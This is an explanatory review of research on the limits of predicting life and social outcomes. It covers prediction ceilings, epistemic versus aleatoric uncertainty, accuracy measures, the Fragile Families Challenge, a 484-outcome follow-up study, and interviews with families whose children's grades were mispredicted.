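# Evidence on the limits of predicting social and political outcomes

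## What a limit on prediction is and how it is measured

Researchers who study the limits of prediction examine how accurately anyone can forecast what will happen to people and societies, such as whether a child will do well at school, a convicted person will reoffend, a song will become a hit, or a government will fall. Sociologists, criminologists, computer scientists and political scientists have made such forecasts on a large scale, sometimes using modern machine learning and thousands of facts about each case, but the results have often been poor. The central question is why these forecasts fall short. The forecaster may lack facts that matter, use the available facts badly, or face an outcome that depends partly on chance.

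A prediction can fail because the data or model is inadequate or because the outcome is random, and the cause determines how much the prediction can be improved. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) contrasts the roll of a die with the return of Halley's Comet. Better data and equations improved predictions of the comet's return but would do little for the die. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) advises that research spending on algorithms is promising where current accuracy is far below the best possible, but a poor investment where the two are close, even if accuracy is low. The cause of failure also determines how much a superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) could improve on present forecasters, because greater intelligence can repair a weak model but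 cannot help predict a truly random outcome.

### Information sets and prediction ceilings

An information set is all the information a method can use to make a prediction. For a forecast of school grades, it might include only family income and teachers' reports up to age nine. A prediction ceiling is the best accuracy any method could reach with a given information set.

Prediction has a ceiling because an algorithm must give the same forecast to people with identical records, even when their outcomes differ. Anderson and Bjarnadottir (2024), in *As good as it gets?*, give the example of two students with the same race, gender, major, grades and test score. If one takes a job at $90,000 and the other at $50,000, no algorithm can predict both salaries correctly from those records. Either salaries are partly random or the students differ in some way the dataset doesn't record.

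Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, express the same idea as a formula. They call people "observationally identical" if they share the same values on every feature, meaning every recorded fact that the forecaster uses. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then the average outcome among such people, and the error of any actual forecast splits into two parts:

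E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X the features and f(X) the forecast. The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among people with the same features, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error. The second term is learning error, the squared gap between the forecast and the true average outcome for that group. A better algorithm can reduce learning error but not irreducible error, which falls only if the researchers change the task, for instance by recording more features.

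"More data" can mean more cases or more features recorded for each case. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, a 2023 working paper by Lundberg and colleagues, explains how their effects differ. More cases reduce learning error but do not change irreducible error. More features reduce irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the number of possible profiles multiplies. Twenty yes-or-no facts already allow about a million profiles, and nearly all of them will be empty in a survey of a few thousand people. Adding features can therefore raise the best achievable accuracy while making the actual forecasts worse.

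Researchers can sometimes estimate how close a model comes to its ceiling. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes dividing the model's reduction in error by the largest reduction achievable with the same features. Anderson and Bjarnadottir estimate the minimum error as the error an imaginary model would still make if it was given all the true outcomes but had to produce similar forecasts for similar cases. They report that the estimate typically comes within 10% of the performance of the true model, but the method carries no guarantee and depends on a judgement about which cases count as similar.

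### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The "irreducible" error in the formula includes the effect of every relevant fact that nobody recorded. To separate such facts from chance, researchers distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys this distinction. More data, better measurement or a better model could remove epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice) would remain even then, because the outcome is partly a matter of chance.

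Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, apply the distinction to social outcomes. They classify errors from poorly measured features, a poorly measured outcome and an imperfect model as epistemic, and only the remaining error as aleatoric. Their "predictive ceiling" is the accuracy that predictions would reach without any epistemic error. This is the ceiling for a perfect information set, and it can be far above the ceiling for any existing dataset. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could ever find out where it lies.

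The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what the forecaster knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could arguably predict a toss, the usual example of chance, with better than even odds. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can capture as structure what a simpler one leaves as noise. *JUCAL* (2026), a machine-learning paper on classification, notes that measuring additional features can in practice reduce uncertainty that researchers had labelled irreducible. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary itself as a modelling choice and adds a further category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the analyst has picked the right variables and categories.

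Researchers also use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently, as *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out. When a study attributes its errors to aleatoric uncertainty, it is worth checking whether the term refers to chance in the world or only to variation that the available features could not explain.

Whether more data could remove uncertainty depends on which data is added. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple example of two regions, A and B, and a hidden switch that is equally likely to be up or down. In region A, every outcome is a fair coin flip regardless of the switch. In region B, the switch completely determines the outcome. A forecaster who has data only from A can do no better than 50–50 when predicting an outcome in B, even after a million more cases from A. A single case from B would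 reveal the switch's position. Young concludes that more of the same data can reduce some epistemic uncertainty, but some can be reduced only by data from a different source. Similarly, a bank that has lent only to people with steady jobs will learn little from more such loans about how unemployed people would repay.

### Measures of accuracy

A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data, so researchers test it on holdout data, which are cases withheld from the model-builders and used only for scoring predictions. Where data are plentiful, Hofman and colleagues recommend dividing the cases into three sets: one for fitting models, one for choosing among them, and one used only once, for the final score.

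R² is the share of squared error that a model removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no improvement, and a bad model can score below 0 on holdout data. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) favour R² because it has no units, so it can be compared between fields, and because it needs no arbitrary line between success and failure. They also express the limit on prediction as an R², equal to 1 minus the fraction of variance that would remain if a forecaster had captured everything systematic about the outcome.

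The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

The F1 score evaluates yes-or-no forecasts. It is the harmonic mean of precision (P, the share of predicted events that happened) and recall (R, the share of actual events that were predicted), or 2PR/(P + R), so it is low whenever either is low. The score depends on where the forecaster sets the threshold for a "yes".

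Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Skill is the gain in accuracy over a simple benchmark model, such as one that always forecasts no change. A forecaster who is right 99% of the time about a rare event has no skill if always predicting that the event will not happen would be just as accurate.

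The same model can look accurate or inaccurate depending on which of these measures a researcher chooses. Hofman and colleagues showed this with one model that predicted the size of cascades in a month of Twitter posts (a cascade is the chain of people who pass on one post, each after seeing it from another). A researcher who scored the model on part of the data with AUC, the probability that a random success ranks above a random failure, could report that the predictions were extremely accurate. If the researcher instead computed R² on all the data, they would report that 60% of the variance remained unexplained.

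### A worked example

Suppose that half the people in a population each have a 10% risk of losing their job within a year, and the other half each have a 30% risk. A forecaster knows every person's risk exactly. How accurate are the forecasts?

The average risk is 20%. Each person's risk differs from that average by 10 percentage points, so the variance of the risks is 0.1² = 0.01. The outcome is either yes or no, and yes occurs 20% of the time, so the variance of the outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. R² is the ratio of the two variances, 0.01/0.16 = 0.0625, which means that perfect knowledge of the risks removes about 6% of the squared error.

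Now suppose someone discovers a fact that splits the 30% group into halves, one with a risk of 5% and the other with a risk of 55%. The variance of the risks rises to 0.04125 and the ceiling to about 0.26.

| What the forecaster knows | R² | Brier score | Correct yes/no forecasts, at best | F1, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 20% average | 0 | 0.160 | 80% | 0.33 |
| Who has a 10% and who a 30% risk | 0.0625 | 0.150 | 80% | 0.43 |
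| Also the fact that splits the 30% group | 0.26 | 0.119 | 82.5% | 0.61 |

The model in the middle row has an R² of only 0.06, but no model could do better. Accuracy can be low even when the risks are known perfectly, so a research team that reported this R² might well conclude, wrongly, that its model was bad.

The bottom row shows that a ceiling depends on the information available to the forecaster as well as on the event. The population is the same in both rows, but in the bottom row the forecaster knows one more fact, and the ceiling is four times as high. Before that fact was discovered, luck seemed to decide who in the 30% group would lose a job, but part of what looked like luck was a fact nobody had recorded. How close a model comes to the ceiling also depends on the information used to set it. A model with an R² of 0.05 achieves 80% of what is possible with the original information,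 but only about 19% of what is possible with the new fact added.

### Individuals and averages

The forecaster in the middle row predicts individuals poorly but totals very well. In a population of 10,000, the two risks imply 2,000 job losses, and if the losses are independent, the actual number will fall within about 80 of 2,000 roughly 95% of the time. This is why Lundberg and colleagues can say that poor prediction of individuals poses no direct threat to research that compares groups. Researchers can estimate group averages well even when the people in each group differ widely.

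Totals are predictable largely because individual errors cancel out, which depends on people's outcomes being independent. If one person's outcome raises the chance of another's, as when listeners copy one another's taste or one protest sets off the next, errors no longer cancel and totals vary far more. A forecaster has to predict a hit song or a revolution as a single case, even though it involves many people.

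An individual's risk is also hard to define. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, Stern (2010) reviews medical prediction and finds that valid methods using different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail this one. Both are defensible, but they will usually differ because they are based on different information.

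*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that researchers cannot measure an individual probability, but they can measure how often an event occurs in a large group, and a model whose forecasts imply a different frequency for that group must be wrong. A model can pass this test and still predict individual cases poorly. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier model of Twitter cascades whose predictions matched actual sizes almost perfectly on average (an R² of about 0.98) but explained only about a third of the variance between individual cascades. They infer that the individual errors come at least partly from randomness in the process. They may be right, but good calibration cannot establish this, since all three forecasters in the table are perfectly calibrated, including the one who gives everybody 20%, and two of them could still improve by learning more.

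### Practical limits and limits in principle

A limit on prediction is practical when the missing information exists, or could exist, but nobody has it in usable form. For example, a survey question may be too coarse, records may be confidential, or there may be too few cases to learn from. A limit holds in principle when no information available at the time of the forecast would remove it. In an 1814 passage that Yan and Rahal quote, Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could compute the consequences, so that nothing would be uncertain to it. If he was right about physics, every limit on prediction comes from a lack of knowledge or computing power.

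Xu and colleagues explain that in chaotic systems, tiny measurement errors grow with time, so forecasts work over a short span and fail over a long one. Anderson and Bjarnadottir put the span for weather at about two weeks. More precise instruments can extend the span but cannot remove the limit, even though the equations may involve no chance. The time span also matters when predicting what people will do. Yan and Rahal remark that it is easier to predict someone's vote at the next election than three elections from now. A claim that something is unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the information available and the time span.

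### Evidence about the cause of failure

One low score cannot separate missing data, weak models and chance. Studies that hold some of these fixed and vary another can do better.

In the common task method, many teams use different models to predict the same outcomes from the same data, and their predictions are scored the same way on holdout data. If very different methods get about the same low score, a weak model is less likely to be the reason, although too few training cases could be limiting all of them. A simple formula predicting as well as a complex algorithm is similar evidence. Neither result shows whether the remaining error comes from facts that nobody recorded or from chance.

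Researchers can test whether missing data contributed to a prediction failure by adding more information, for example by moving from surveys to government registers that cover a whole population. If accuracy jumps, missing data was part of the problem. If it doesn't, missing data may still have contributed, because the researchers may have added the wrong facts. Interviews with people whose lives went against the forecast can reveal facts and events that the data lacked, but an explanation found in hindsight doesn't show how much the same fact would have improved accuracy across a population.

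Chance is easiest to see when researchers can run the same process more than once. If the same songs compete in several separate groups of listeners and different songs win, the songs' own qualities cannot explain the difference. Researchers can also repeat a process in a computer simulation. Because they set the rules, they can calculate the limit on prediction, but that limit applies to the real world only to the extent that the rules resemble it.

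Forecasting tournaments, in which people or AI systems answer the same questions about future events, provide evidence of how accurate forecasts can be. If one forecaster reliably beats the rest, the others' errors were not all due to chance, and the highest accuracy possible with the winner's information is at least as high as the winner's score. Failure by every entrant is harder to interpret, because it may mean only that nobody has yet found the right facts or method.

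## Competitions to predict individual lives from survey data

When one researcher predicts people's lives badly, a more skilled researcher might have done better. The common task method addresses this objection by having one organiser set a problem and letting many teams try any technique they like. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the method to DARPA, a US defence research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s to check whether the AI researchers it funded were making progress.

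In these competitions, the teams never see the holdout cases and the organiser chooses the measure of accuracy, so better-than-expected predictions cannot be put down to overfitting or a flattering choice of measure. Worse-than-expected predictions also cannot be blamed on one team or technique. Matthew Salganik, the Princeton sociologist who led the best-known study of this kind, told Maffeo and Rudin in a 2020 interview that if he had tried alone and failed, people could have said he was not very good at machine learning or had not tried the right technique.

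### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik's study used data from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the families at the child's birth and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. By the time the child was nine, they were questioning the mother, father, child and teacher on subjects from school and discipline to early delinquency. They also visited homes to give vocabulary tests, measure height and weight, and observe the neighbourhood. Researchers had already used the data in more than 750 journal articles.

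In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe how they turned this survey into a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, which ran from March to August 2017. The study's staff had collected the age-15 data but had not yet released them, so no outside team could know the answers. The organisers gave the teams 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

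- the child's grade point average
- the child's "grit", a measure of passion and perseverance
- the household's material hardship, such as being unable to afford food or a doctor
- whether the household had been evicted
- whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job
- whether that caregiver had taken part in job training

For half the families, the organisers also released these outcomes so that teams could train their models. They divided the other half into a leaderboard set, on which teams could check their scores during the competition, and a holdout set, used only for the final scoring. Having the training outcomes made the task easier than a true forecast, because teams could learn how facts about children at age nine relate to outcomes at age 15 from other children of the same generation. Someone forecasting in real time would have had to learn this from older children.

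The organisers received 457 applications and valid submissions from 160 teams. The best submissions reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) by about 11%, and an R² of 0.05 reduces it by less than 3%. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that he had expected much better and was still not sure how to make sense of the result.

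Eviction, job loss and job training are yes-or-no events like those in the worked example above, where even perfect knowledge of the risks gave an R² of only 0.06. A score of 0.05 is therefore not enough to tell how far the teams were from the best possible score.

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the winning predictions of grades, grit and job loss. *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge* (Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues, 2018) describes their method. The team first discarded variables that barely varied or had more than 80% of their values missing, which left 5,168. They then turned each possible answer to a multiple-choice question into a separate yes-or-no variable, which raised the number to almost 25,000, or about twelve for every household in the training data. With so many variables and so few households, a model can easily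 fit coincidences that don't hold in new data. For most of their models, they therefore kept only the variables that shared the most information with the outcome, or those selected by a LASSO regression, which sets the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero. They fitted a penalised linear regression and two kinds of model built from decision trees, then averaged the predictions, giving more weight to the models that had done best on the leaderboard. The team's predictions were at most 20% better than predicting the average.

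Salganik and colleagues also built a simple benchmark regression with only four variables, which an expert in the field chose. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, marital status and education. The fourth was the outcome measured at age nine, or a closely related measure. The best submissions were only somewhat more accurate than this benchmark, and many were less accurate. Simple models have also been nearly as accurate as complex ones in research on reoffending.

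The ranking of the leading teams depended partly on chance. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that when researchers repeatedly redrew the test cases at random, the top-ranked model for predicting grades changed more than half the time.

### Agreement among the teams

The teams used a wide range of techniques but made very similar predictions. For every outcome, the two submissions that differed most were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth.

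Low accuracy alone could produce much of this similarity. Forecasters with little useful information should keep their forecasts near the average, which also puts them near one another. Suppose two teams each make well-calibrated forecasts with an R² of 0.2. The mean squared gap between each team's forecasts and the truth is 0.8 times the variance of the outcome. The mean squared gap between the two teams' forecasts would be only 0.4 times that variance, even if they were uncorrelated. The teams' forecasts could therefore be much closer to each other than to the truth even if the teams had found none of the same patterns.

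Combining the forecasts is a better test. If the two teams in this example had found entirely different patterns, averaging their forecasts would raise the R² from 0.2 to 0.3, and the best combination would raise it to 0.4. When Salganik and colleagues combined the real submissions, accuracy did not improve substantially. This suggests that the teams had mostly found the same patterns, and that pooling their work would not have produced a much better model.

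The teams also made their largest errors on the same families. Every team predicted many cases accurately and a few badly, and the size of an error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. The hardest cases were usually far from the average, such as children with unusually high or low grades, or families that had been evicted. Xu and colleagues infer from these shared errors that some people are systematically hard to predict, and that this limit is intrinsic, so changing the algorithm cannot remove it.

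The shared errors are weaker evidence than that. Suppose that 6% of households are evicted and every team gives every household a 6% chance. The squared error will be 0.88 for each evicted household and 0.004 for each other household, whatever technique the teams used. The evicted households would then look "hard to predict" only because they were evicted. Some of them might have been easy to predict from a fact that nobody had recorded, such as a landlord's plan to sell the building.

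### The 484-outcome study

Six outcomes are too few to show whether life outcomes in general are hard to predict, since the organisers might have happened to choose difficult ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, including Salganik, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, ranging from whether a teenager had ever taken honours courses to how often the family ate dinner together. They reported the results in a 2026 preprint, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*.

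The researchers automated the work instead of recruiting teams. For each outcome, they built as many as 340 pipelines, each of which scaled the variables, selected up to 50 of them and fitted a model. They tried many settings for each kind of model, which brought the total to as many as 15,160 models per outcome. They chose the best pipeline on one part of the data and scored it on another, so that a lucky fit would not inflate the score. They used only 2,121 families, half of the total, and set aside the other half to check their results after peer review, so the published figures are provisional.

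The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the selected pipeline was no better than predicting the average. The automated procedure does not seem to have been much worse than the human teams. Five of the Challenge's six outcomes were among the 484, and for all five, the best Challenge score fell within the 95% confidence interval of the new estimate.

Cantrell and colleagues then measured skill by comparing each winning pipeline with a one-feature benchmark. This was a regression on the variable with the strongest linear association with the outcome in the training data, so it required no expert knowledge. The median gain in R² was only 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06. The table gives the scores for some of the outcomes.

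| Outcome at age 15 | R² of the winning pipeline | R² with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver is married to the child's other biological parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Child's height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Child's body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with asthma | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Doctor has diagnosed the child with attention-deficit disorder | 0.29 | 0.35 |
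| Material hardship in the past year | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Child's grade point average | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Because some outcomes had high scores, the low scores on others can't mean that the survey data were too poor, or the sample too small, to predict anything. But the most predictable outcomes are mostly things that change slowly or were already settled by age nine, such as a marriage, a body type or a past diagnosis. For many of them, one variable predicted the outcome almost as well as the full model.

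Height was only an apparent exception. The winning pipeline's R² was 0.29 higher than the benchmark's (0.62 versus 0.33), but the benchmark's only feature was the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine, the benchmark's R² also rose to 0.62. The gap existed because the benchmark lacked this obvious predictor, not because the complex models had discovered anything subtle about growth.

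R² was much lower for grades than for height, but adding variables more than doubled it, from 0.07 to 0.17. Interviewers had not asked about grade point average at age nine, so the benchmark could not use an earlier value. The Challenge's four-variable benchmark was better in this respect because it used a suitable substitute chosen by an expert. The apparent gain from a complex model therefore depends on how carefully the benchmark was designed.

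Cantrell and colleagues also found that outcomes concerning only a parent were easier to predict than those concerning only the child, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02, although the R² values of the groups overlapped a great deal. Interviewers had asked parents many of the same questions in earlier years, which may explain part of the gap, but it remained when the researchers looked separately at outcomes with and without an earlier measurement. Adults' lives may also be more stable than teenagers', though the study was not designed to test this.

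### Missing facts, few families and untried methods

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the Challenge does not satisfy their two conditions for inferring that life outcomes are unpredictable in themselves. First, the models must be varied enough, and the training data large enough, for the best model to come close to the highest accuracy possible with the available features. Second, that maximum must not be low merely because researchers failed to record important features or measured the outcome badly.

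The sample was probably too small to meet the first condition. The Challenge teams used many varied methods but had only 2,121 training households, and Cantrell and colleagues trained on fewer still. The preprint contains signs of learning error. Predicting the average always scores about zero, so the ceiling cannot be negative, yet many pipelines had negative scores. For 31% of outcomes, the winning pipeline also did worse than the one-feature benchmark, even though that benchmark was among the candidates. Cantrell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing the best pipeline with so little data. Some of the negative scores may be sampling noise, but a procedure that often fails to select a better simple model could also miss many weak predictors that together would improve predictions in a larger sample.

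A larger sample may not help much. Salganik told Maffeo and Rudin that he did not know how adding more families would change the results, and said of a sample a million times larger, "who knows?" Cantrell and colleagues expect accuracy to rise with sample size, but with diminishing returns. They plan to rerun their procedure on all 4,242 families, which will give some indication of how much the small sample mattered. Government registers offer far larger samples but contain different facts. In a Dutch competition to predict births, predictions from a small survey that asked about people's plans to have children were better than those from registers.

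Newer methods might also reduce learning error. Cantrell and colleagues used only standard techniques similar to those in the Challenge. They did not test tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which developers train in advance on many prediction tasks so that the models can adapt to a new table of data. Such a model might find patterns in 2,121 households that older methods could not, though the researchers acknowledge that this is an open question. If it scored much higher, the agreement among the 160 teams would have reflected a weakness that their methods shared.

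The second condition is that the organisers of the Challenge removed all genetic and geographic information from the data to protect the families' privacy. Location could plausibly matter for eviction and job loss, since rents, housing courts and employers differ from place to place, and genes could matter for some of the child's outcomes. Neither study can show how much this information would have improved the predictions.

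All six Challenge outcomes were also self-reported, so some of the apparent unpredictability may be noise in people's answers. Suppose such noise makes up 30% of the variance in reported grades. Even a perfect forecast of children's real grades would then have an R² of only 0.7 against the reported ones, and a score of 0.2 would correspond to about 0.29 without the noise, which would still leave most of the variance unexplained. Cantrell and colleagues found some evidence of such noise. Scales that combined several survey questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, as one would expect if random errors in individual answers partly cancel out.

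The results may not apply to other groups or outcomes. The families in the survey were poorer than average and lived in large cities, adolescence is an unsettled time, and six years separated the last predictors from the outcomes. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study of people in their forties in which models predicted total income and employment poorly but reached an R² of 0.53 for hourly wages. They conclude that prediction will very likely be poor with the data typically available, especially for young and marginalised people, but not that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

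Agreement among the teams is good evidence that no technique in common use in 2017 would have done much better with the same variables and households. But their predictions would have agreed just as closely if the survey had left out a decisive fact as if the outcome had depended on luck. All the teams also learned from the same 2,121 households, so if a useful variable happened to look useless in that sample, they were all likely to overlook it.

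Sara McLanahan, who had led the survey since the 1990s, said in Princeton SPIA's *Research & Policy Briefs* (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which. Salganik doubted that there was "some magical 13,001st variable", because going from four variables to nearly 13,000 had improved the Challenge's predictions so little. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says it is plausible that lives are inherently unpredictable over a six-year gap.

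Salganik's argument is reasonable if the missing facts resemble the recorded ones. But social scientists chose all the survey's questions, and a different kind of fact could improve predictions a lot even if another thousand similar questions improved them little. More competitions on the same data cannot test this, because any missing facts are not in the data. To look for them, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the survey.

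## Why some lives were mispredicted

Lundberg and colleagues wanted to learn what had happened in the lives that the Challenge's algorithms got wrong. Their team of 16 researchers did 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. Where they could, they spoke to both the child, by then a young adult, and the main caregiver. They focused on one of the six outcomes, the child's grade point average at age 15, which runs from 1.00 (worst) to 4.00 (best).

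The team chose families by the size of the prediction error. As Lundberg and colleagues explain in the working paper, they began with the 1,591 families in the holdout set, kept the children born in three cities, and compared each child's grades with the forecast from the most accurate Challenge entry. In each city they sorted the children into three equal groups by forecast. From each group they took the child who had most exceeded the forecast, the child who had fallen furthest short, and three at random from those in between. That gave 45 families. Seven did not take part and the team replaced only two of them, so the sample had slightly too few children who had done worse than forecast.

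Two researchers attended each interview. The lead interviewer did not know the child's grades or the forecast, and asked the family about the child's life from birth, focusing mostly on ages nine to 15. The second interviewer knew how the child had done and asked follow-up questions at the end.

### Four children

Bella (all names are pseudonyms) had married parents with steady jobs, and her mother remembered her as a nice, friendly child. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that her forecast grade average was 3.06 and her actual average was 1.50. After the last survey used for the forecast, her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed and withdrew, and Bella began getting into fights at school and eventually dropped out.

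Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could see him. In the one term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games instead. The forecast for his grade point average was 3.15, but he reported 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and he told the interviewers that he got As in all his other years.

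Lola did better than forecast, scoring 3.75 rather than the predicted 3.04. Her mother had been involved in dangerous illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school, and later converted their basement so that she and her mother could live there. The survey had not recorded this network of helpers.

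Hennessey's forecast was 2.71, and her actual average was 1.25. When asked at nine how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In the interview she described physical fights and times when her mother threw her out of the house or called the police. An algorithm could not use her answer to distinguish her from other children who had chosen it. A finer scale would have helped only if the relationship was already that bad when she was nine.

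Lundberg and colleagues use these cases to illustrate three sources of what they call irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. Bella and Charles were affected by events that happened after the data were collected. Lola was affected by something the survey could have recorded but didn't, and Hennessey by something it recorded too coarsely.

### Too many facts and too few families

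Learning error is the gap between a forecast and the true average outcome for people with the same record. It can't be seen in a life story, so Lundberg and colleagues infer it from the number of quantities a model would have to estimate. Suppose an expert could cut the survey's 12,942 variables to the 1,000 most useful, and knew that only those variables and their pairwise interactions mattered. A model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities, more than 200 for each of the 2,121 families in the training data. Better theory could reduce that number, but the researchers see no evidence that anyone yet knows enough about how lives unfold to do so.

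The interviews suggested that accurate forecasts might need even more variables. A wealthy family in another state mentored one boy, and another boy's landlord built a gym in the basement for him. But hardly any other child in the survey had a landlord like that, so even if the survey had recorded the gym, an algorithm would have had almost no cases from which to learn its effect.

For this reason, Lundberg and colleagues expect that life outcomes will usually be hard to predict from long-running surveys. They allow for exceptions when the time span is very short or when an earlier value of the same outcome predicts the later one well. The 484-outcome study by Cantrell and colleagues fits this expectation, but it used the same survey, so it can't show that other surveys would give the same result.

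### Yan and Rahal's objection

Yan and Rahal object to the word "irreducible". Outcomes that are hard to predict from today's records may become easy to predict as records change, and they think life trajectories could even become "trivial to predict". They also worry that the word could lead policymakers to conclude that bad outcomes are unpredictable and give up on using better predictions to prevent them.

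Written as a sum, their own division of error into epistemic and aleatoric parts looks like this:

true outcome = current prediction + gain from better features + gain from a better-measured outcome + gain from a better model + aleatoric error

Yan and Rahal treat the gap between an existing model's forecast and the true outcome as a sum of four parts. The first is the change in the forecast when the model is given a perfectly chosen and perfectly measured set of features. The second is the further change when it is also trained on outcomes recorded without error. The third is the change when the true relationship between features and outcome replaces the model. The remaining gap between that last forecast and the true outcome is aleatoric. Yan and Rahal assume that the relationship stays the same over time, which is a strong assumption about something like schooling.

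The two schemes sort the same errors differently.

| Source of error | Example | Lundberg and colleagues | Yan and Rahal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few families to learn the pattern | All forecasts | Learning error | Epistemic (model) |
| Relevant fact not recorded | Lola's helpers | Irreducible error | Epistemic (features) |
| Relevant fact recorded too coarsely | Hennessey's answer about her mother | Irreducible error | Epistemic (features) |
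| Event after the data were collected | Death of Bella's father | Irreducible error | Epistemic if earlier facts gave warning of it, otherwise aleatoric |

Part of the dispute is about wording, since Lundberg and colleagues call this error irreducible only for a given task. The difference in the last row is more substantial. An event when a child is 12 cannot appear in data that stop at age nine, but its causes may already exist by then. If Bella's father died of a heart condition, a doctor might have been able to detect it years earlier, but if he died in a car crash, probably nobody could have predicted it.

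### How much of one miss was avoidable

Charles's grades were 1.40 points below his forecast. How much of that could a better-informed predictor have removed?

A better model would not necessarily have made a more accurate forecast for Charles. He was usually an A student, so a model that accounted better for his usual grades might well have forecast more than 3.15 and missed by more. The "gains" in the formula reduce error on average across many people, but any of them can increase it for one person.

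Better features would have helped a little. Data collected at age nine could not have included the basement, but might have shown that Charles loved video games and needed supervision. If those facts implied a 10% chance of a similarly bad term, and straight As otherwise, the best forecast would be only about 0.2 points lower than for a child certain to get As. Removing most of the error would have required knowing which term would go wrong, and asking about it in a survey shortly beforehand.

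The biggest improvement comes from the choice of outcome. If the researchers wanted to know how well Charles did at school in general, one term's grades were a poor measure. By his own account, he got 1.75 in ninth grade and As in the other three years of high school, which would average about 3.4. The original forecast would then have been only 0.3 too low. If they wanted to predict that particular term, the 1.75 was correct and most of the miss was bad luck, at least for someone forecasting six years ahead. How much of the error is aleatoric therefore depends on what is being predicted. Yan and Rahal make a similar point about having children. Predicting whether someone will ever have a child is a different task from predicting when, and involves a different amount of chance.

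Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know when the epistemic part has been eliminated. To know this, a researcher would need to have measured every relevant fact perfectly and found the true model, and could not confirm having done so. Researchers also can't foresee what they will be able to measure. Until recently, for instance, collecting data on epigenetics (chemical changes that affect how genes work) wasn't practical.

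This is logically correct, but it can be taken too far, because someone can always reply to a failed prediction that the decisive fact is still missing, and no result could refute them. That reply becomes less plausible if researchers add one rich source of data after another and accuracy barely improves. Yan and Rahal themselves call for studies that vary the information set and measure how fast each kind of error falls.

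### The problem of hindsight

Lola's story suggests that the interviewers could have found an explanation for any child's grades. If she had averaged 1.75, her mother's illegal activities would have explained it as convincingly as the neighbour and grandparents explain her actual average of 3.75. Most childhoods include both setbacks and good luck, and someone who knows the result can choose whichever fits.

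Not telling the lead interviewer how the young people had done at school was a sensible but limited precaution. The young people knew, and had had years to form a view of why. Lundberg and colleagues also included a question about grades in English, maths, history and science in the interview guide, so the lead interviewer was likely to find out during the conversation.

The team deliberately included the families with the largest prediction errors, which adds to the difficulty. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, a psychology paper, reviews evidence that people underestimate the role of chance and that extreme outcomes are especially likely to be partly due to it. Some of the largest errors may have occurred only because a teenager misremembered a grade, but an interviewer who looked for a cause in that teenager's life would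 probably have found one.

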